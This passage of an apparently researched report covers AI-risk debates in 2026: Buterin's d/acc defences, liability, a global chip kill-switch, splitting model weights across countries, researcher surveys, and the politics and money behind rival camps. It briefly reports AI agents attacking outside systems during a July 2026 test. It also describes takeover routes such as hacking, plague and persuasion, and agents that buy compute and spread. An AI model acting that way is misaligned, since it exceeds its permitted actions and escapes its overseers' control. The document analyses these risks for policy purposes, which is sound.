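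Some defenders can keep up. Microsoft fixed more than 1,400 flaws in October 2026, more than in any earlier full year (Krebs on Security, "Microsoft Patches More Than 1,400 Security Flaws," October 2026). Volunteers who maintain free software have far fewer people to check each report. VulnCheck reviewed Anthropic's public list of flaws that its AI had found, and counted 217 marked as fixed and another 4,866 reported to maintainers (Infosecurity Magazine, "Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes," November 2026). About 4% were therefore listed as fixed, though that share should rise because some of the reports were recent.

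A software patch protects only those who install it. Microsoft released a patch two months before the WannaCry attack of May 2017, but many British hospitals hadn't installed it and had to cancel appointments. Attackers can also compare a program before and after a patch to find the flaw it fixed, and AI makes this faster.

The most useful defensive AI would write and test software repairs. In the August 2025 final of a contest run by DARPA, the American military's research agency, AI systems found 54 of the 70 flaws that the organisers had planted in real software, and correctly fixed 43. The average task cost about $152. Maintainers still have to check that a repair doesn't break something else.

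### Why biology is slower

Air filters and vaccines take longer to deploy at scale than a software patch, which a company can copy to a million computers in a day. Filters have to be manufactured, installed by electricians and replaced when they clog. Britain approved its first Covid vaccine about eleven months after scientists published the virus's genetic sequence, and fully vaccinating about half of the world's people took another year. Buterin hopes for a vaccine that people everywhere can make locally and spray into their own noses within a month of an outbreak.

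The argument about covering the whole border is also weaker in biology. A program has a limited number of flaws, but an attacker can choose among an enormous number of possible viruses, and nobody can make a vaccine against each in advance. Filtering the air avoids this problem because it works on every airborne virus, known or unknown. But it doesn't stop diseases that spread by touch or food, so an attacker might switch to those.

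Filters and lamps also have to be in place before an attack. If novices are likely to get much more help from the next generation of models, software companies may be able to respond in weeks, but building owners will need years. This is a good reason to start with biology, and it strengthens the case for keeping dangerous biological knowledge out of models in the meantime.

### Making people pay for weak defences

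The objection Buterin found most compelling came from people in AI safety, who told him that his programme might work over fifty years but superintelligence might be only six years away. He had not called for any specific measures to slow dangerous technology, and he wrote the January 2025 essay in response.

He first explained why he distrusts most AI regulation. California's SB 1047 used training cost to decide which models to cover, but soon afterwards the Chinese company DeepSeek trained a leading model for about $6 million. He also thinks a military is the most likely cause of an AI catastrophe, and governments usually exempt their own militaries from safety rules.

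He prefers liability because it doesn't depend on how developers train a model or what the training costs. He would start with users, since they decide what the AI does and, if liable, would favour tools that follow their instructions closely. Many users couldn't pay for the damage from a large disaster, so he would also make companies liable if they develop models or offer them as a service. OpenAI was the user, developer and provider in the July 2026 incident, when AI agents attacked outside systems during a test.

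His most unusual proposal is to hold people liable if an AI hijacks their equipment and uses it in a catastrophe. Suppose a $10,000 upgrade would cut a company's yearly chance of a hijacking from 1% to 0.5%. If a hijacking costs the company $500,000 and costs strangers $4.5 million, the upgrade saves the company only $2,500 a year on average, so the company won't buy it. If the company also had to compensate the strangers, the upgrade would save it $25,000 a year on average.

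Such liability would give millions of owners a reason to improve their security without inspections, but it would also punish people who are victims themselves. Hackers used hundreds of thousands of home cameras and routers in the Mirai attacks of 2016, and few of the owners could have known. It would be better to hold the makers of those cameras liable than the households. Buterin warns against putting liability everywhere, because fear of lawsuits can keep small developers out. Liability also can't deter an army, or a company that expects nobody to survive to sue it.

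### A switch for the world's AI chips

If liability proved too weak, Buterin would want the world to be able to cut its available computing power by 90–99% for one or two years. Manufacturers would put a security chip in industrial AI hardware, but not in laptops or phones. Three major international bodies, at least one of them without military ties, would each publish a weekly digital signature, a code that only that body can produce but any chip can check. The hardware would keep running only if it received all three signatures.

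The signatures would be the same for every device, so the three bodies would have to keep all of the hardware running or none of it, and couldn't stop a rival country's machines while leaving an ally's on. Buterin hopes this would prevent the exemptions for armed forces that weaken other rules. Having to go online every week would also be annoying enough to discourage anyone from extending the scheme to home computers.

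The switch would let any one of three institutions stop the world's AI data centres by refusing to sign. If each had a 1% chance a year of doing so through error or political pressure, the chance that at least one would do so in a given year would be about 3%. Requiring only two of the three signatures would reduce that risk, but then two institutions could keep the data centres running even if the third refused to sign in a real emergency.

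Installing the chips would take years. If the world's stock of AI chips doubled annually and every new one had the switch, older chips would still provide an eighth of the computing power after three years. The switches could not cut computing power by 99% for almost seven years, unless owners scrapped the older chips.

Better methods would also weaken the effect of the cut over time. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed for a given ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, the chips left after a 90% cut could do about as much in two years as 90% of the original chips could at the start. After a 99% cut, the figure would be only about 9%. These figures are somewhat too pessimistic because research would slow down with fewer chips, but the deeper cut is clearly much safer.

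Buterin calls both liability and the switch temporary, because within five years a laptop will probably be able to do what only a supercomputer can do today. He thinks a year of wartime urgency can be worth a hundred years of complacent work. Covid vaccines are the best evidence for this, but they took about one year instead of the usual ten or so, which makes a tenfold gain easier to defend than a hundredfold one. A tenfold gain would still leave most of the world's buildings without new ventilation.

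### Splitting a model between countries

In the November 2026 essay that criticised Alexander's plan for careful companies to stay ahead, Buterin also proposed ways to stop a single company from controlling superintelligence. One proposal is a "transparent sandbox" that physically splits a model's weights across several jurisdictions, according to EconoTimes' *Buterin Says Closed AI Race Could Put Global Power in Few Hands* (2026).

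The simplest way to do this is to keep different layers of a model in different countries. Each word passes through all the layers in turn, so no country could run the model without the others, even if it seized the data centre on its own territory.

Distance would slow the model down. Light in a fibre-optic cable takes about a tenth of a second to travel from London to Tokyo and back, so a model split between the two cities would produce at most about ten tokens a second in each conversation, though it could hold many conversations at once. That speed may be acceptable for cautious research, but it would be a serious handicap against a rival that runs its whole model in one building. Each country could also stop the others from running the model, and countries that agreed to run it together could still misuse it. Splitting a misaligned model would make it harder for the model to copy itself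 and escape, but would not align it.

Buterin's other proposal goes in the opposite direction by giving many people strong models, including open-weight ones, so that no organisation has a decisive advantage. EconoTimes' *Vitalik Buterin Calls for AI Safeguards Beyond One Company* (2026) reports that he would combine this with distributed defences, cryptographic checks and oversight across borders. A cryptographic check could, for example, let a company prove which model it was running without publishing the model. He also objects that AI companies' plans to share their wealth would mainly help their own countries' citizens and give everyone else no enforceable claim.

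*Contra Scott on SURA* asks what Buterin would do if he were more convinced that superintelligence was near and more opposed to open weights. Nobody can both publish a model's weights and split them up for safekeeping, but Buterin could want splitting only for the most dangerous systems. Someone would then have to decide when a model had become too dangerous to publish, and Moonshot and DeepSeek would have to accept the decision.

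### Who decides what is defensive

Many protective tools also help attackers. An AI that finds flaws is useful to whoever gets it first, and a biologist may have to study how a virus evades immunity in order to design a vaccine. Nielsen points out that many countries call their nuclear weapons defensive. He objects to the rule that a technology is offensive if one group can use it to kill another, because a group could kill people by withholding a vaccine, and that doesn't make vaccines offensive.

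Buterin accepted in his essay that some technologies are hard to classify. He compared defence with freedom, which people find a useful idea even though they disagree about which policies increase it. A practical test is whether people would be content for their enemies to have the technology too. An air filter passes because nobody is worse off when an enemy's hospital has clean air. A missile shield may fail the test because a country that can block retaliation can attack more safely. America and the Soviet Union limited such shields by treaty in 1972 partly for that reason. AI that finds software flaws passes only where those flaws can be fixed quickly.

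Defence sometimes requires the kind of gatekeeper that Buterin wants to avoid. Anthropic gave selected organisations early access to its best model for finding software flaws so that they could repair their software before attackers caught up. The head start probably helped, but Anthropic had to choose who got it, and the defenders it left out were no better protected than before.

Whoever pays for defensive technology also has to decide what qualifies. Buterin has long worked on ways to share that decision. Under quadratic funding, a project that receives donations c₁, c₂ and so on gets a total of

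(√c₁ + √c₂ + …)²,

with a central fund paying the difference as far as its money allows. A hundred people who give $1 each would earn a project $10,000, while one person who gives $100 would earn it only $100. The formula rewards broad support, but Buterin accepts the criticism that it quickly becomes a popularity contest, in which unglamorous software that everyone depends on gets little.

His newer method, deep funding, asks jurors to compare two projects at a time, because people are bad at judging absolute value. In one study he cites, people offered about $80 whether the money would save 2,000 birds or 200,000. Competing AI models then estimate the remaining comparisons, and the fund relies on the models that best match the jurors' judgments.

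These methods are better at rewarding helpful projects than at discouraging harmful ones. When Buterin persuaded a funding programme to let people pay to reduce a project's share, many people hated it. He concludes that communities find it very hard to respond to harm without a central body. This is a serious difficulty for d/acc, because Bostrom's original advice was to delay dangerous technologies as well as speed up protective ones.

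### Who has paid for it

A school that cleans its air also protects its pupils' grandparents, who pay the school nothing. Nielsen gives the example of Covid vaccines, whose makers kept almost none of the value they created. He thinks the world would be better off in the long run if they had made ten times the profit, because others would then have had more reason to prepare for the next pandemic.

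Decentralisation makes the problem worse, because a company can charge more for a product it controls and Buterin wants products that nobody controls. In January 2025 he acknowledged that the leading projects in most of his fields, including vaccines and brain–computer interfaces, were still proprietary.

Much of the early money came from a windfall in 2021, when the creators of Shiba Inu, a joke cryptocurrency, sent Buterin a huge quantity of it. He gave much of it to Covid relief in India, and about $100 million later went to Balvi, a fund he set up for research on airborne disease. The grants Buterin lists have supported far-ultraviolet lamps, air monitoring in India and Sri Lanka, cheap molecular tests and EPIWATCH, a system that searches public data for signs of epidemics. Balvi requires the projects it funds to be open source.

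Some investors have tried to make defence profitable. A programme described in the 80,000 Hours interview with Buterin paid founders of defensive start-ups a stipend for twelve weeks and had the option to invest $250,000 afterwards. In October 2025 the OpenAI Foundation promised $25 billion for curing diseases and protecting against AI's risks, but did not say how much would go to each.

Apart from that promise, these sums are tiny compared with the roughly $300 billion a year that Jones thinks America could justify spending to reduce existential risk from AI. The funders have paid for prototypes and trials, but few people live or work in buildings with the defences that Buterin describes yet. Governments could do much more by setting standards for indoor air, as they did for drinking water, although that would mean relying on a central authority again.

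### Superintelligence that attacks or simply takes over

Buterin lists three ways an AI might take over the world: hacking computers, releasing a plague, and persuading people to trust it or to distrust one another. D/acc includes defences against each. Strong defences would make a takeover harder for an AI only somewhat more capable than the people and machines resisting it, but a far more capable one might find a route nobody had thought to defend. The defenders' own AI might also be misaligned, and none of these defences would stop people from gradually losing influence as companies and governments stopped needing them.

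Nielsen raises a related worry about "recipes for ruin", simple ways to destroy civilisation that nobody has discovered yet. He thinks d/acc is very sensible if no such recipes exist, but if some do, the only workable protection may be to avoid discovering them, and d/acc includes no way to do that. Faster research, even for defence, could bring such a discovery closer.

Some opponents of central control hope that many AIs of similar strength will keep one another in check, but Buterin doubts it. In his interview with 80,000 Hours, he explained that if every AI improves exponentially, their relative strength stays the same, but if they improve faster than exponentially, the leader pulls away. Suppose an AI's ability *x* grows at the rate *x*², and two AIs start at 1.1 and 1. The leader is 10% ahead at first, 22% ahead after half a unit of time, and eleven times as capable after nine-tenths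 of a unit.

Buterin has tried to preserve such a balance before. Ethereum's developers worried that a single fault could affect everyone because most of the network ran on one program, Prysm. They cut Prysm's share from above 70% to below 45%, but only by campaigning, and superintelligent AIs might not respond to such social pressure.

His long-term answer is to avoid creating minds that act independently of people. Developers would build tools first, then connect them to people more and more closely through devices such as brain–computer interfaces, until humans and machines together formed a superintelligence. He thinks this combination would be less likely to do something nobody wanted, because people would take part in each decision. He would like security-minded open-source developers to lead this work, since a company that can read from and write to people's brains would have alarming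 power.

Nielsen is more pessimistic. He could change the code of his open-source browser, but in practice he uses what its makers give him, and he expects the same of technology inside people's heads. AI that writes software on request has weakened this objection since 2023, though people still have to know what to ask for. Competition is a bigger obstacle, because companies already sell agents that work for hours without supervision, and their customers want to hand over whole tasks.

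## Who holds these views, and whether their interests explain them

Most Americans think AI is developing too fast, but pollsters don't ask them to choose between e/acc, d/acc and a treaty on superintelligence. AI researchers are more divided on the pace. Nearly all the people leading the argument have money, a career or an election at stake, so each side accuses the other of arguing from self-interest.

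### What AI researchers think

Katja Grace, of the research group AI Impacts, has led four surveys of AI researchers since 2016. In 2024 she and her colleagues surveyed 1,580 people who had presented papers at major AI conferences, most of them academics without company ties. Alexander (2026) reports in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* that over half saw at least a 10% chance that AI would wipe out humanity or permanently disempower it, and that 72% wanted safety research to have a higher priority.

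*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, describes the 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers. Depending on how the question was worded, between 38% and 51% gave at least a 10% chance of AI causing human extinction or similar disempowerment. When one version simply asked how probable it was that future AI advances would cause this, the median answer was 5% and the mean was 16.2%, so a minority must have given much higher figures. Yet 68% thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones, and the researchers disagreed about whether faster or slower progress would be better for humanity.

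Only 15% of the roughly 20,000 researchers whom AI Impacts contacted in 2023 took part. If all the others had put the risk below 10%, only 6–8% of those contacted would have put it at 10% or more. AI Impacts' *FAQ*, in which Grace defends her own method, gives good reasons to think the true share is much higher. The invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress", and 95% of those who answered any question finished the survey. Respondents who had given little or no thought to the effects of smarter-than-human machines also gave a median of 5%, so the overall median can't be explained by people who were already worried being more likely to take part.

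Self-selection can matter a great deal elsewhere. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the audience at a public event on AI risk at Harvard gave a mean answer of 50.5% to a similar question before the discussion began.

A larger survey suggests that researchers are less alarmed. For *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O’Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) questioned more than 4,000 researchers in the summer of 2024. Tech Brew (2025) reported that 54% saw more benefits than risks in AI, 33% saw about as many of each, and 9% saw more risks. The team also asked what worried researchers most, and concluded in RAI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that it wasn't the existential threat. Grace points out that this survey had a response rate of only 4%. The two surveys are compatible in any case, because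 someone can put the chance of extinction at 5% and worry more about misinformation, which is already here.

Opinion may have shifted since 2024. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported in November that more than half of the AI researchers in a new survey favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. That figure combines people who agree with Amodei and people who agree with Yudkowsky, although the two groups want very different policies.

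Experts are also split on whether power over AI will be concentrated. The US Council on Foreign Relations surveyed 350 experts about the world in 2035. Of these, 46% expect the ability to develop frontier AI to stay with a few actors, while 54% expect it to spread to dozens of states and other groups.

### What the public and technology workers think

In an October 2026 poll, 64% of Americans thought AI was developing too fast, 27% thought the speed was about right and 8% thought it was too slow (Ortutay and Sanders 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*). Eight in ten wanted the government to prioritize protecting workers and keeping AI under human control (also reported in Labow 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). Slightly fewer than half thought competing with China was highly important. In September, CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*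 found that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it.

These polls show that accelerationists are far from public opinion, but they don't show that the public shares Amodei's reasons for slowing down. A truck driver who told the Associated Press that he feared for his job would gain little from a law on biological weapons. The polls also don't measure how many people follow each movement. The 8% who find AI too slow are closest to e/acc, but many of them may never have heard of it. Supporters of d/acc want some technologies to go faster and others slower, so a single question about speed can't identify them.

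Evidence on technology workers is weaker. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, notes that senior executives were among those who signed the July statement on pacing. But the signatories chose to sign, so nobody can infer their colleagues' views from theirs.

### The camps in autumn 2026

*The A.I. Wars Have Three Factions, and They All Crave Power* (Schneier, 2023) distinguishes people who fear a distant catastrophe, people alarmed by present harms such as deepfakes, and people who care most about profit or national security. A forum post, *The “public debate” about AI is confusing for the general public*, describes a similar three-way split between "doomers", "realists" and "boosters", in which two sides unite against the third on almost every important issue. Doomers and realists think boosters play down the risks. Realists and boosters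 think extinction shouldn't be a big worry now. Boosters and doomers think realists refuse to see how quickly AI is advancing.

By autumn 2026 the heads of several AI companies no longer fitted this triangle, because they were asking for a slowdown while building the technology. Campaigners didn't accept them as allies. In November a group of public figures accused Anthropic of recklessness in the Future of Life Institute's *Leading figures condemn Anthropic for reckless race to recursive self-improvement* (2026). OpenAI's leaders were divided. Altman endorsed pacing, while its president, Greg Brockman, helped fund a political campaign for light regulation.

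The camps' histories also overlap. Justen remarks that Yudkowsky both did more than anyone to warn the world about extinction and helped to launch DeepMind. Yudkowsky had introduced its founders to Peter Thiel, who became an early investor.

Republicans disagree with one another too. Bannon wants tighter control of AI, while Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent insists that America can't pause because China won't. Dean Ball, who helped write the Trump administration's AI plan in 2025, now works at OpenAI. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) quotes his warning that "a genuine loss of control event is entirely possible" unless people act. He imagines AI agents that earn money, buy their own computing power and spread across networks.

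### The charges of self-interest

The Chinese commentary *五个男人的一台“AI末日”戏* (Huxiu, 2026), whose title means roughly "Five men put on an 'AI doomsday' show", attributes a selfish motive to each of the five best-known participants. The last column of the table lists what each motive doesn't explain.

| Person | Position | Alleged interest | What it leaves unexplained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei | Slow down | A reputation for safety raises the price of Anthropic's shares | He discussed the danger in 2013, before Anthropic or OpenAI existed |
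| Altman | Slow down | Safety is a dignified excuse for postponing OpenAI's listing after heavy losses | He called superhuman AI probably the greatest threat to humanity in early 2015, before OpenAI existed |
| Musk | Slow down | His company is behind and needs time to catch up | He gave similar warnings in 2014, nine years before he founded xAI |
| Huang | Keep going | Nvidia sells the chips | Very little, though he is right that AI hasn't replaced radiologists, as some people predicted |
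| Trump | Keep going | Anger about data centres could cost his party votes | Most voters think AI is developing too fast, so opposing a slowdown is a poor way to win them over |

The essay attributes Amodei's warning to his company's approaching share offering and Altman's to his company's postponed one. This reasoning applies whether or not a company sells shares, so it explains little in either case.

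Its complaint about broken promises is stronger. OpenAI removed a ban on military uses of ChatGPT in 2024 and later dropped the word "safely" from its statement of purpose, and Anthropic gave up its promise to halt training if it couldn't guarantee adequate safeguards. These broken promises are better evidence of competitive pressure than of insincerity. Companies that believed their own warnings would have reason to strengthen such commitments, but they might also drop them for fear that less careful rivals would overtake them.

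Accelerationists have interests as well. Andreessen's firm invests in AI start-ups that regulation could burden, and Verdon runs Extropic, a company that designs AI chips.

### Alexander's defence of the companies

Alexander is not neutral, since he wants a worldwide pause and helped write the *AI 2027* scenario with Kokotajlo, one of the people he cites. He argues that experts outside the companies are as worried as those inside, that the companies' leaders were worried before they had companies, and that warning people about your own product would be an incredibly stupid plot.

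Alexander supports his first point by citing the survey by Grace and her colleagues, and two of the three scientists who shared the 2018 Turing Award for deep learning. Geoffrey Hinton left Google in 2023 to speak about the danger, and Yoshua Bengio began speaking about it the same year. Alexander writes that neither was affiliated with a major AI company, which is true of Hinton only after he resigned. The survey supports Alexander's point better, because in 2023 the median risk was at least 5% both among researchers in industry and among those in universities.

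He has documents to support the second point. A 62-page record shows Amodei discussing strategy with Yudkowsky in October 2013, when Amodei had no job in technology. In a 2017 podcast, Amodei worried about an arms race and hoped that AI organisations would cooperate. The same year he hired Page Hedley, a former public-interest lawyer, who suggested to OpenAI's executives that AI companies might form a coalition and eventually work with an international body. Amodei's proposals of September 2026 are similar to these ideas, so he can't have invented them for a share offering.

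These documents refute the charge that Amodei made up the danger, but not the charge of regulatory capture, because someone can sincerely fear a catastrophe and still prefer the safety rules that suit his company. The gap between Amodei's public proposals and the bill that Anthropic circulated privately is better evidence about regulatory capture than anything he said in 2013.

Alexander also mentions in brackets that the third Turing Award winner, Yann LeCun, isn't worried and runs a $3 billion AI company. But LeCun was dismissing the danger years before he founded that company, although he worked for Meta at the time. If Amodei's early beliefs count in his favour, LeCun's should too.

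### Donors and the campaign against safety groups

The safety movement does have rich donors, as its critics point out. Justen discloses that Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, funds the journalism centre where he works, and calls it a major player in the debate. Most of Coefficient Giving's money comes from Dustin Moskovitz, a Facebook co-founder and early investor in Anthropic. Buterin gave the Future of Life Institute a fortune in Shiba Inu coins in 2021. Such donors can decide which concerns get money for staff and offices. But the institute has attacked Anthropic, which would be strange if these donors were paying for a campaign to protect the company.

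Johnston (2026), in *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, makes the same accusation against the critics of safety advocates. Johnston used AI tools to collect more than 10,000 tweets from dozens of accounts that attacked safety advocates, and sorted them into nine lines of attack, such as calling effective altruism a "doomer cult". All nine rose sharply after 8 September, when the researcher Jacob Coxon announced that he had resigned from Anthropic, in posts that drew 173 million views. Many of the tweets came from accounts linked to the White House, Andreessen Horowitz and political groups that the industry supports.

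Johnston also takes a side in this debate, as the founder of the Midas Project, which campaigns for AI companies to keep their safety promises. He concedes that many well-funded groups are spreading warnings about AI and that they deserve scepticism too. He also found active critics with no known industry ties, including a few on the left.

His evidence shows that people with an interest in light regulation promoted the backlash, but not that they organised it, since any story with 173 million views will provoke many people to reply at the same time. To find out whether the backlash was unusually coordinated, he would have to run the same analysis on the accounts that promoted Coxon.

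### What the money bought in the midterms

Both sides spent heavily on the November 2026 elections through super PACs, American committees that can spend unlimited sums as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. Leading the Future wants light regulation and national rules that override state laws. Andreessen and Horowitz gave it $25 million each, and Brockman and his wife were also among its largest donors. Public First wants stronger safeguards. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Amodei gave Public First $1 million, and that Anthropic gave millions more to an associated non-profit on condition that it didn't spend the money on elections.

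AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 seats in Congress, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). That is about 2% of the $3.69 billion in outside spending on House and Senate races that Semblen counts in *The 2026 midterms, analyzed*, though the AI groups concentrated their money on a few races.

Their largest fight was a Democratic primary in New York, where Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, a co-author of the state's RAISE Act, and Public First spent about $15 million to support him. Sledge's total for the race is slightly lower, at $21.3 million, or 42% of everything the two networks spent on primaries. Bores lost despite the greater spending on his side, but the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety.

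Leading the Future's biggest bet on a competitive general-election race also failed. Linked groups spent $4.8 million supporting Darline Graham, a Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina, but she lost to a Democrat who called her "Data Center Darline". On the same night, voters rejected data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures. Altman had said in October that AI money in politics clearly wasn't working.

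Election results may understate what the money achieved. Leading the Future spent most of its general-election money on safe seats, where it couldn't change the result but might earn the winner's goodwill. Other legislators may also have noticed the consequences Bores faced for writing an AI law. Votes in the next Congress will be a better measure of both effects.

### What a motive can show

People's motives affect how much weight their word deserves. Suppose a listener thinks there is a 10% chance that the next models will be very dangerous, and that a chief executive would warn about a real danger 90% of the time. If he would raise a false alarm only 10% of the time, his warning should raise the listener's estimate to 50%. If warnings help his business so much that he would give one 80% of the time even without any danger, the estimate should rise only to about 11%. His motive makes the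 warning very weak evidence, but it doesn't make the danger any less likely than it was before he spoke. The same reasoning applies to reassurance from a company that sells chips.

A source's interests matter most for facts that only a company can observe, such as how an unreleased model behaves. Outside evaluators can help verify those facts. Interests matter much less for arguments that anyone can check, such as Jones's calculation of how much risk is worth taking, which would be equally sound if Nvidia had paid for it.

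Sacrifices are better evidence of sincerity than words. When Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, he refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company, although he risked losing about $2 million in shares. Coxon probably gave up millions too. Private statements are also useful evidence. Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) reproduces Coxon's claim that the fear "is not a marketing stunt", and that executives tone it down in public. Anthropic's delay in training its next model is more ambiguous, because the company lost time but may also have impressed customers who want a careful supplier.

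Even a large sacrifice shows only that someone believes a claim. Sincere beliefs within a company can also come to match its financial interests, because people who think their employer is risking human lives tend to resign, and those who remain are more comfortable with the risk. Companies and investors could better show that self-interest doesn't explain their views by supporting rules that hurt them. Anthropic could back a law that restricts its own models while it is ahead of its competitors, and Andreessen Horowitz could back one that burdens the start-ups it has invested in.
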